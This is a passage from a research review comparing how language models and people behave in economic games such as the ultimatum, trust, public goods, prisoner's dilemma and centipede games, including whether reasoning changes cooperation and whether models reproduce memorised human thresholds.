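Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model, which agrees with Li and Shirado. But o3-mini, the only model tested at several reasoning efforts, contributed more as its effort setting went up, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The last step of that rise is uncertain because the high setting had only one run. o1-preview also had one run, while the others had five each.

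o3-mini's earnings fell even as its contributions rose. At high effort, its average payoff of 37 tokens was lower than the 40 that players would have earned if nobody had contributed or used sanctions. The likely reason is punishment, since each token spent on it destroys four tokens in total, whereas a reward only moves a token from one player to another. Reasoning at greater length made o3-mini more willing to contribute and relatively more inclined to punish. Homo economicus would do neither in a final round.

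People punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished. Three of the five reasoning entries were closer to the human ratio of punishments to rewards than any ordinary model was. This complicates the finding that o1 punishes less than GPT-4o, although the ratio doesn't show how often a model punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons the models wrote for their choices. Players whose cooperation grew over time were 63 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than players whose cooperation collapsed. Players in collapsing groups more often cited the game's equilibrium or the benefit of free-riding. For example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

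Models' written explanations of their choices aren't always reliable. In a different set of choices, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that behaviour varied with a fact about the other party, although the written reasoning didn't clearly attribute it to that fact. The researchers recommend studying models' choices as well as their stated reasons, especially for closed models whose full reasoning outsiders can't see.

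### Quick decisions, reflection and intelligence in people

Li and Shirado took the phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" from the title of a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak. In that paper's four-person public goods experiment, people contributed more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. Rand and colleagues concluded that cooperation comes from intuition and that reflection can suppress it. If so, reasoning would reduce cooperation in models in the same way it does in people.

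The human result has not replicated well. *Registered Replication Report* (2017), a multi-laboratory project proposed by Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen, repeated the experiment. Among people who obeyed the time limits, the only ones the original paper counted, the difference was 10.4 percentage points, compared with 15.3 in the original. With everyone included, time pressure had little or no effect (Medical Xpress, 2017).

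Leaving out people who miss a deadline can make time pressure seem to increase giving when it has no effect. If generous people decide in five seconds and selfish people in fifteen, a ten-second limit leaves only the generous people in the hurried group. That group then gives more on average than the unhurried group, even though hurrying changed nobody's choice. The replication's results fit this kind of selection, with time pressure having no effect on cooperation.

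There is better evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate when they meet repeatedly. For *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run. The effect was strong in games where a gain now brings a larger loss later, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

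The effect also depends on what players know about one another. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. Intelligence seems to help people see that cooperation pays, but they also need to believe that their partner sees it. The o1 groups behaved quite differently from Proto's more intelligent groups, so it is hard to treat o1's defection as the natural result of careful thought.

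### The models of 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of all six of Li and Shirado's games on the reasoning models of 2026. The nearest comparison is *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, in which de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. They tested Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, then the newer Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at length before answering.

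The researchers also varied the partner's reputation and the facial expression the model saw after each round. If both players cooperated, each earned 5 points, and if both defected, each earned 3. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other player 2. Some partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the other player cooperating.

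Claude's overall cooperation rate averaged 57% in both the older and newer generations, while OpenAI's rose from 43% for GPT-4o to 54% for GPT-5.2. The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Affonso found that Anthropic's frontier models were similarly sensitive to their partners' behavior.

The newer models differed most in round 20, the last round. In that round, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners, as homo economicus would, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated with them, giving up 2 points if the partner also cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's expression.

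de Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does, so that self-interest and the common good agree. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and the newer ones every time. Some of the older models' explanations show them trying to match an uncooperative partner without noticing that this cost them points. The newer models' reasoning raised cooperation where cooperation paid, and two of the three newer models also cooperated in some final rounds where it didn't.

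The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of models differ in much more than reasoning. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones did so only in a separate set of runs. So the study can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it is evidence against the idea that reasoning models defect whenever they can.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this more directly by varying how much Gemini reasoned in a prisoner's dilemma where the model received a signal of how similar the other player was. At the lowest of four settings, the prompt asked only for a decision. Gemini's pattern of cooperation was much the same at all four, and the only noticeable difference was that the change between defecting and cooperating was gradual with little reasoning and very sharp with a lot. Even a selfish player may cooperate with a near copy of itself, reasoning that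 the copy will probably make the same choice.

What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell when the models were shown more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of its choices in the prisoner's dilemma when shown the last two rounds, and in 21% when shown the last 80. Removing the instruction to reason often reduced this decline.

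But in the ten combinations where cooperation stayed at 95% or above, the models' written reasoning contained more language about long-term consequences. To test whether such reasoning affected cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model whose cooperation had collapsed, on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training examples.

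About 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. The researchers selected examples by their style of reasoning, not by the final choice, but they accept that this doesn't fully separate the effects of the two. The prompts also told every model to aim for its own long-term reward. If the training did teach Mistral to look ahead, it could be cooperating more to increase that reward, without any greater concern for the other player.

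## Rejecting unfair offers

Li and Shirado found that reasoning lowered the smallest offer some models would accept and raised it for others. Interpreting either change requires knowing why a responder turns down money. A person who refuses $2 out of $10 may want both players to end up equal. She may be angry, or want to teach the proposer that low offers fail. Or she may be following a habit from everyday bargaining, where a reputation for refusing bad deals helps later, even though she won't meet this proposer again. A language model might also refuse simply because its training text describes people refusing.

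All of these reasons lead to the same choice in the standard ultimatum game, so experimenters have had to change the game to tell them apart.

### Why people turn down money

According to Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than from a computer, and argued that a computer's offer is less insulting because there is no intention behind it. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that people often reject human offers below 40% of the total, but reject a computer's offers significantly less often.

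A responder who simply disliked unequal amounts would treat offers from people and computers alike. The comparison is therefore evidence against this motive, but it doesn't show that anger drives rejection. A computer can't spend its share, so someone who dislikes being poorer than another person also has less reason to reject its offer.

Two newer experiments, both from 2025 and cited by Niszczota and Antoniou, suggest the opposite. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded more when a language model made the offer, and Borthakur and colleagues found that people rejected low offers more often from an AI than from a person. One explanation is that people suspect someone of using the machine to avoid blame for a greedy offer.

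In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share but the proposer keeps his, so she can't be rejecting to retaliate. Fehr and Schmidt's formula, in which α measures her dislike of being behind, also predicts no rejections here. Suppose the offer is 20 out of 100. Accepting leaves her 60 points behind and is worth 20 − 60α. Rejecting leaves her 80 points behind and is worth −80α. Accepting is better by 20 + 20α, so a stronger dislike of being behind gives her more reason to accept.

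Yet *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30 to 40% of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70% in the standard one. The rate was similar in a private version, in which responders couldn't use a rejection to show the proposer their anger. Yamagishi and colleagues see anger as a commitment device. Someone who reliably gets angry at bad offers earns a reputation that discourages people from making them, but the person also gets angry when nobody is watching. On this view, rejecting an offer in a one-off laboratory game resembles using a bargaining habit from ordinary life in a setting where it no longer helps.

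*Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* found that participants rejected some unfair offers in private and more in public, which suggests that both emotion and the consequences of rejecting matter.

In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) found that responders rejected offers far less often when rejecting couldn't hurt the proposer. They criticised earlier studies for using preprogrammed offers or asking responders to decide in advance, because responders might doubt that a real proposer was involved. In their own experiment, real proposers chose between an equal split and an 80–20 split favouring themselves. The proposers didn't know which of the two games they were playing, so unfair offers were about equally common in both.

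Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. Unfair offers also made people frown, as measured by electrodes on the face, but frowning didn't predict rejection. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject unfair offers to punish the proposer or restore equality. The anger was mild, however, averaging at most 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, so a worse insult might have had more effect.

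In Yamagishi's experiments, people rejected offers in the impunity game about half as often as in the ultimatum game, and in Buskens's about a fifth as often. Anger or habit may therefore explain a substantial share of human rejections, but probably not most of them.

People can reject unfair offers for emotional reasons without losing their temper. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010), in *I'm Worth More than That*, found that people with a generally positive disposition rejected more unfair offers, perhaps because they had a higher sense of their own worth. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* considers another explanation, that responders compare an offer with the one they expected. Since people reject offers for several reasons, a model's lower rejection rate doesn't show that any particular reason has stopped affecting its choices.

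### Sad and disgusted responders

Earlier experiments found that sadness and disgust make people reject more unfair offers. *Sparks of Rationality* tested whether the same holds for language models. It used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, two Llama 3.1 models, and reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Olmo3-7B. The total to be divided ranged from $5 to $15, and the models received every whole-dollar offer below half the total, 47 in all.

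The researchers induced an emotion either by telling the model to pretend to be a person feeling it, or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

Sadness and disgust raised the rejection rate in most of the models. The main exception was the non-reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, where the effects were weaker or reversed.

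With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B still rejected more unfair offers under sadness and disgust, even though it chose between simple gambles almost exactly as someone maximising expected money would. When the prompt supplied the emotion, the model used it as a premise in its written reasoning and worked out what a person in that state would do. The rejection results are standardised changes from a neutral condition, so they don't show whether reasoning by itself makes a model accept more low offers.

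None of the 47 offers was an equal split, so a model that had become more likely to refuse any offer would look the same as one that had become more sensitive to unfairness. *Sparks of Rationality* also acknowledges that the models' training text probably covers how emotions affect play in this game. A model told to act sad may only be reproducing what it has learned about sad people.

### A game in which rejection pays

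A model that rejects 20 points out of 100 and accepts 40 in the standard ultimatum game behaves much like a person, but it could do so because it weighs unequal payoffs or because it has learned that people refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf built a set of simulated experiments called SILICA partly to separate these explanations. It includes four versions of each game: a standard one, one that changes only the story and labels, one that also shifts the numbers, and one that changes the payoffs so that the well-known human behaviour is no longer profitable.

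In the version of the ultimatum game described earlier, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who maximises her own payoff therefore rejects every offer below 40, while one who keeps to the human threshold of about a third still accepts 33, which is 7 points less than she would get by rejecting.

Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish these two responders in the changed game, because both reject lower offers and accept higher ones. When models played against themselves, seven of nine never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf's fixed offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points) avoid this problem. If a model's threshold is the highest offer it usually rejects, a threshold of 37 maximises its payoff in the changed game.

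He tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, and all of them were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

| Model | Responses when rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Rejects 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepts 40 and above |
| Qwen3-14B | Threshold rises from 25 in the standard game to 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Threshold rises from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Threshold falls from 33 to 10 |
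| Mistral-7B | Threshold falls from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma2-9B | Threshold stays where it was |
| Qwen3-32B | Threshold of 30 appears, with none in the standard game |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepts every offer, as in the standard game |
| Phi3-mini, Llama3.1-8B | Rejections are too few and irregular to locate a threshold |

The row of three unmoved models is inferred by elimination from Bin Tareaf's descriptions of the other nine. By his count, only R1-Distill, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, put its threshold where the payoffs require. Qwen2.5-7B may have done so too. He says that it moved only part of the way, but accepting and rejecting 40 pay the same, so a threshold of 40 does not lower the model's payoff unless it also made mistakes at lower offers.

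Several other patterns are hard to explain as preferences of any kind. Gemma2-9B and Qwen1.5-7B rejected almost every offer in the standard game, even equal splits. Qwen2.5-14B refused 33 points when refusing left it with nothing, but accepted 33 when refusing would have given it 40. Making rejection more profitable shouldn't make a responder reject less. Mistral's threshold also fell, though it was initially high enough that the model rejected equal splits.

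So some of these models' rejections did not track payoffs. This supports the imitation account's claim that fair-looking play did not come from weighing payoffs. It is weaker evidence that the models were copying people, since people hardly ever refuse an equal split.

For Bin Tareaf, the clearest case of a memorised threshold is Qwen3-32B. When rejection paid 40, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. The boundary is close to the human one. However, a small concern for the proposer could produce the same choices. Suppose a responder values each of the proposer's points at *w* of her own, and the proposer gets nothing after a rejection. She accepts an offer *s* when:

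*s* + *w*(100 − *s*) ≥ 40

At an offer of 33, a responder accepts if *w* is at least 7/67, or about 0.10. At 30, *w* must be at least 10/70, or about 0.14. A responder with a *w* of 0.12 would therefore reject 30 but accept 33 and 37, and she would accept every offer in the standard game.

Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40. Generosity could explain this only if *w* were at least one third. Bin Tareaf concludes that such a model isn't responding to the situation. That is the simplest explanation for a model that never rejects anything, but the model could also be accepting because this raises the players' combined payoff from 40 to 100. The test can distinguish a remembered threshold from selfish calculation, but not always from generous calculation.

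Sticking to the human threshold also loses very few points in this test. If each of the nine offers came up equally often, a responder who always made the most profitable choice would average 41.7 points. One who refused only offers up to 30 would average 40.6, and one who accepted everything would average 32.2. Recalling the human threshold and calculating the most profitable choice lead to different answers only on the offers of 33 and 37.

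The summary scores can also mislead. R1-Distill's choices were consistent with the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% for all the models. But a model that rejected every offer would be right about six of the nine and score at least 67%. Similarly, an average rejection rate can make a model with no threshold look as if it is following the payoffs.

The evidence about reasoning is limited because R1-Distill was the only reasoning-trained model tested, and other features of its training could explain its result. Bin Tareaf calls the finding exploratory. The models he tested were small and open-weight, so their results may not carry over to frontier models. Responders don't give anything away, so the test can't show whether older models' gifts as dictators were imitation.

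### Other signs of memory

Researchers call it contamination when a model reproduces published results from its training text. The prisoner's dilemma in SILICA is a clearer example than the ultimatum game. In the changed version, cooperating earns a player more in every round, whatever the other player does. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in rounds one to nine, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is familiar from human experiments and textbooks, but here it only loses the player points. Three of ten models defected in the last round.

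Researchers can't rule out contamination by asking a model whether it recognises the game. Bin Tareaf asked the models to identify each experiment from its instructions, and their success at this didn't predict how they played.

He also reports a result that he was at first too quick to attribute to the models' memory. In the naming game, 24 copies of a model meet in pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten. For six models, the copies settled on a shared name within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his test could detect agreement. In the five cases with surviving records, the copies matched from the first interactions, always on the first name in the list. This looked like recall of published experiments, in which groups of people also settle on a shared name.

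But every copy had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each copy, those five models still reached agreement, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions. The copies still shared a preference for certain names, but the fixed order had hidden the negotiation between them. A rejection threshold near the human one could have a similarly mundane cause, such as a preference for round numbers.

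### Enforcing a norm

If costly punishment enforces a norm, it should make the other players behave better. Bin Tareaf tested this in a ten-round public goods game with four copies of the same model. In one version, each copy could give up 1 point to take 3 from another player. This option raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison.

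The four models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions, while the two that never punished contributed the same with or without the option. Low contributions may provoke punishment, so this pattern alone doesn't show which caused which. But the four models contributed less than they did in the same game without punishment, so having the option probably reduced their contributions. The punished players may be as much the problem as the punishers, since people usually contribute more after being punished. In these groups, less punishment would not have reduced cooperation.

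To study whether people want models to enforce norms, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 people in the United States how socially appropriate it was for a responder to reject each possible split of 10 units of money. Each participant judged one of three pairings, which were two humans, a model proposing to a human, or a human proposing to a model. The model always acted on a person's behalf. To measure shared norms rather than private opinions, they offered a bonus to participants whose rating matched the most common one.

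They expected people to find rejection less appropriate when a model did it, because people usually think of machines as tools, not enforcers of fairness. They found no significant difference overall (*p* = 0.17). The norms may still differ, but ratings ran from −1 to 1, and the 95% confidence intervals for individual offers make a difference larger than 0.2 unlikely.

People were stricter about models that divide money. In a separate experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for both human and model dictators, but they rated every split that favoured the dictator as less appropriate when a model chose it. In the American experiment, participants also found it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half when a model made the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such an offer seems unfair to the person the model represents.

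An assistant that accepts every positive offer is therefore more compliant than these norms require. However, participants were predicting what others would find acceptable. They may want something different from their own assistant, since every offer it refused would cost them money.

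## Trust and reciprocity

In the trust game, the receiver decides how much to repay a sender who has already taken a risk, so the game shows how players respond to a kind act. Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game is a response to an unkind one. The sender's choice in the trust game is harder to interpret, because a transfer may be a gift, a bet that the receiver will return more than the sender gave, or both.

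### Separating the gift from the bet

A sender breaks even when the receiver returns a third of the tripled amount. A selfish sender who doesn't mind risk therefore sends everything if she expects more than that, and nothing if she expects less. People return about 37% on average, which is close to the break-even share, so a small change in her expectation can switch her between sending everything and sending nothing.

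In a dictator version of the trust game, the experimenter still triples the transfer, but the receiver can't return anything, so whatever the sender passes on is a gift. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that people sometimes send money even then. If a player sends $5 in the standard game and $2 in the dictator version, the $3 difference is a rough measure of how much the player sent in the hope of getting money back.

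The amount sent in a trust game is only a rough measure of trust, because possible repayment also makes generosity cheaper. If receivers return 30% of the tripled amount, each dollar sent costs the sender 10 cents on average and leaves the receiver $2.10 richer. A generous sender might therefore send more than they would without repayment, even if they expect to lose money.

The starting amounts also affect what the sender does. If both players begin with $10, a sender who dislikes being behind has good reason to send nothing in the dictator version, since each dollar sent puts her another $4 behind. If only the sender begins with $10, sending $2.50 leaves both players with $7.50. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, she sends that amount if β, her dislike of being ahead, is above 0.25.

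The receiver moves last, so in a one-shot game they can't return money in the hope of getting more back later. They may still return some to reward the sender's trust, or because they dislike ending up richer than the sender. Experimenters could separate these motives by giving the receiver the same sum without the sender having any choice in it.

### What models send

In early trust game experiments, language models sent a large share of their money. Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models 53 personas with names, genders and other details, and GPT-4's median transfer was 70% of its money, according to *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025). Ou and colleagues ran their own games between November 2023 and January 2024 with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini). Without a persona, all three sent about half, not significantly different from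 what people sent in a similar experiment.

When a model plays a described person, its choices may reflect how it predicts such a person would act. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) based its personas on answers to the World Values Survey. With both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano, personas of higher social class and education sent more money in the trust game, but the average amount differed between the two models. The researchers also built a dictator version and a seven-round version, though their main results are from the standard game.

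Affonso scored newer models' trust on an index from 0 to 1, using the standard trust game, a ten-round version, and a game in which an employer sets a wage and a worker chooses how much effort to make. Scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Because one of the games is repeated, a high score may partly reflect expected future returns.

Affonso describes the pattern as parallel to the one for cooperation, but a model that scores high on trust doesn't always cooperate often. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59 on trust, above the Anthropic average of 0.57, yet it cooperated in only 20% of rounds in the cooperation games. GPT-5 Nano is also an exception, with an unusually low trust score for an OpenAI model. The average for all eight OpenAI models was 0.40, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.45.

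A model could transfer little because it expects receivers to return little. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured such expectations in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. They used the answer to generate five new exchanges, showed those to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. Five exchanges are too few to determine the answer, so each answer shifts slightly toward the model's own expectations. After enough repetitions, the starting examples no longer affect the answers.

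Of the 20 models, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, which has a mean of 37.2%. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast gave lower estimates. If either estimate is below a third, a selfish sender who held it should send nothing, and even a moderately generous one would have reason to send less. The newer models' lower estimates aren't part of a clear trend with capability, though. How closely a model matched people was not significantly related to its score on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

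The prompt can also change how much a sender's decision depends on the money it expects back. For example, one prompt in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) includes an instruction to think about what the receiver could return.

### What models repay

In the one-shot games run by Ou and colleagues, Claude returned about 23% of the points it could, Bard 27% and ChatGPT-4 32%, compared with 17% for people. These figures are lower than the usual human average of 37% partly because they count the receiver's own 12 starting points as available to return. If a sender passes on 8 of her 12 points, the receiver holds 36 and must return 22% of them to repay her. A sender would profit from any transfer at ChatGPT-4's rate, but at the human rate of 17% she would roughly break even on 4 points and lose on 8 or 12.

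Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison with humans. Each chatbot played both roles, deciding how much to trust and how much to repay, usually in 30 one-shot games per request. The human players were 82 women from an earlier study of testosterone and may not be typical.

The repeated game helps show how much repayment is strategic. When people knew they would play six rounds with the same partner, they returned 34% in the first round, twice as much as in a one-shot game. ChatGPT-4 also increased its repayment, to 51%. But Claude and Bard returned about 17 to 21%, less than in the one-shot game, even though returning more could now earn them more in later rounds. Their one-shot repayments were therefore unlikely to be a strategy carried over from repeated games.

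Guan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash returned more than a third of the tripled amount on most transfers, enough for the sender to profit. The amount it returned rose roughly in line with the amount sent, but the share went up and down, with no clear sign that greater trust earned a larger share.

There is little newer evidence about how models behave as receivers. Yan and colleagues asked models to predict another player's repayment, though they treat the results as a measure of the models' own trustworthiness. They also had GPT-4.1 choose repayments itself. Its expectations predicted those choices only slightly better than the human distribution did, with a correlation of 0.82 in both cases. Affonso recorded the amounts returned but doesn't report them by model. Saxena and colleagues had some of the newest models play the receiver, but published only scores averaged over seven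 roles.

No one appears to have published one-shot repayments for successive generations of the same developer's models. These repayments would show a loss of reciprocity most directly, but they have the least evidence, and the studies above can't establish whether newer models reciprocate more or less than older ones.

### Cooperation in a known last round

The best data on reciprocity in recent models come from Affonso's repeated cooperation games. In most rounds of such a game, as with the sender's choice, cooperation may be selfish, because a player may cooperate to keep the partner cooperating. A known last round removes that motive. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates in that round scores 2 points less than by defecting if the partner cooperates, and 1 point less if the partner defects, with no later rounds to make up the loss.

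Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, always cooperating earns 30 points over ten rounds. Always defecting earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, the most possible. So a player who cares only about points and expects to meet players like this should look cooperative until the last round. Defecting in all ten rounds, the own-payoff benchmark, is best against a partner whose moves don't depend on the player's, such as one who always defects.

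The table gives the share of games in which each model cooperated in the first, ninth and tenth rounds, followed by its cooperation rates after the other player had cooperated or defected.

| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
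| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round in 57% of games, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games in every round up to the ninth, then never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in less than 3% of games in every round.

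GPT-5 Nano is closest to the benchmark, but Gemini 3 Pro looks more like a capable homo economicus facing partners who reciprocate. Affonso compares Gemini's play to a 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, played almost the same way, although Affonso presents this as a Google pattern. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, cooperation in the last round rose from 32% to 59%, a move away from self-interest.

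These figures come from few games. Opus 4.6's rate is based on 72 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between 45 and 68%. The frontier models also played only against fixed programs, some of which always defect, while the human figure comes from people playing each other.

Defections by the programs in round nine probably explain most of the games in which Opus 4.6 did not cooperate in the last round. Overall, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after one defected. With 59% of opponents cooperating in round nine, those rates would lead it to cooperate in 57% of last rounds. Its cooperation did not fall between rounds nine and ten, so it seems to have treated the last round like any other.

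### Four kinds of reciprocity

Affonso uses the two conditional rates to sort models into archetypes:

- **Strict reciprocators** cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. Most Claude models belong here.
- **Grudge-holders** also pass 60% after cooperation but stay below 3% after defection. He places Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in this group.
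- **Unconditional defectors** cooperate less than 20% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection, as GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash do.
- **Anti-reciprocators** cooperate more after defection than after cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B is the only one, with 14.3% after cooperation and 22.2% after defection.

Models between these groups are classed as moderate or weak reciprocators. GPT-4.1 is classed as a strict reciprocator, although its 1.5% rate after defection meets the definition of a grudge-holder.

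The rates are not enough to justify the term "grudge-holder". A player who holds a grudge keeps defecting even after the partner starts cooperating again, while a tit-for-tat player forgives as soon as the partner cooperates. Neither cooperates immediately after a defection, so telling them apart would require looking at what a model does once its partner has returned to cooperation.

Gemini 3 Pro always defects in the last round, which also lowers its rate of cooperating after its partner cooperates. If a ninth of its moves after a partner's cooperation came in the last round, its rate in the other rounds was about 87%, much closer to Opus 4.6's. Before the last round, both models mostly cooperate after their partner does, and a selfish player could do the same.

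The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 behaved very differently. In the trust games run by Ou and colleagues, human senders passed on about 14 percentage points more after a receiver had returned 10 points more in the previous round. Chatbots without a persona showed no such response, and Claude even sent less. The two studies used different games, so comparing them can't show how much models have changed. But the strong reciprocity of several newer models doesn't fit the idea that models simply lose reciprocity as they improve.

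### A value or a missing calculation

Affonso suggests that Claude's frontier models pursue cooperation for its own sake, as a terminal value. Their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But he accepts that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. A model that copied its partner's previous move and ignored the round number would produce the same results.

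If Claude does have such a value, a dislike of unequal payoffs fits its choices better than unconditional concern for the other player. Cooperating with a defector in the last round would give the defector 5 points instead of 1, yet Claude rarely cooperates after a defection. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who expects her partner to cooperate in the last round values cooperation at 3 and defection at 5 − 5β, so she cooperates if β is at least 0.4. If she expects her partner to defect, she defects whatever her α and β.

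Results from the last round of the prisoner's dilemma also vary between experiments. De Melo and colleagues likewise found that Claude cooperated with generous partners to the end. But in their last round Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation, so its defections in Affonso's games don't show that it will exploit every partner who can no longer retaliate.

The centipede game is a separate test of backward induction. Two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn for six turns. The player who takes gets 75% of the pot, and the other player gets 25%.

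At the sixth turn, player B can take 180 or pass. If she passes, the players split the pot equally in the fair-end version of the game and get nothing in the zero-end version. A selfish player B takes in both versions. Player A foresees this at the fifth turn, so she takes 150 rather than pass and get 60. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn. At the first turn, player A takes 30 because she would get only 20 if player B took next. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) gives the same equilibrium for centipede games in general, with the first player taking at once.

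Saponara and colleagues asked eight models for a decision at each turn and measured the probability of taking. On most turns, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always took. Backward induction would produce this pattern, but so would taking the larger share without reasoning about later turns. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B also had an overall success probability below 23% on a test of whether they understood the game.

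GPT-5.1 passed at every turn of the fair-end version. Passing at the sixth turn gave it half the pot when it could have taken three quarters, with no future rounds and no need to predict anyone's behaviour. In the zero-end version, where passing at the end would leave both players with nothing, it became much more likely to take in the second half of the game. Its choices therefore depended on how the game ended, which is evidence against it passing out of habit. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took every time from the third turn onward. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been correcting a tendency to please users, but they didn't test this.

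In one game, GPT-5.4 came clearly closer to the own-payoff benchmark than GPT-5.1 did, but it didn't follow the benchmark fully because it did not reliably take at the first two turns. All eight models answered without reasoning first, so they had little chance to work backward from the end of the game.

None of the eight was a Claude or Gemini model, so this experiment can't settle whether Claude cooperates in the last round because it values cooperation. Affonso ran centipede games with all his models and measured how often they took the pot at the equilibrium turn, but he reports this only as part of a broader score for strategic depth. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on strategic depth with thinking turned on, yet its overall cooperation rate barely changed, from 39.8% to 39.3%. This hints that its cooperation may be a value, but Haiku is a smaller model than Opus, and the rate covers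 all rounds. A better test would have Opus work out the equilibrium of the ten-round game before playing it.

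## Playing, advising and being given a goal

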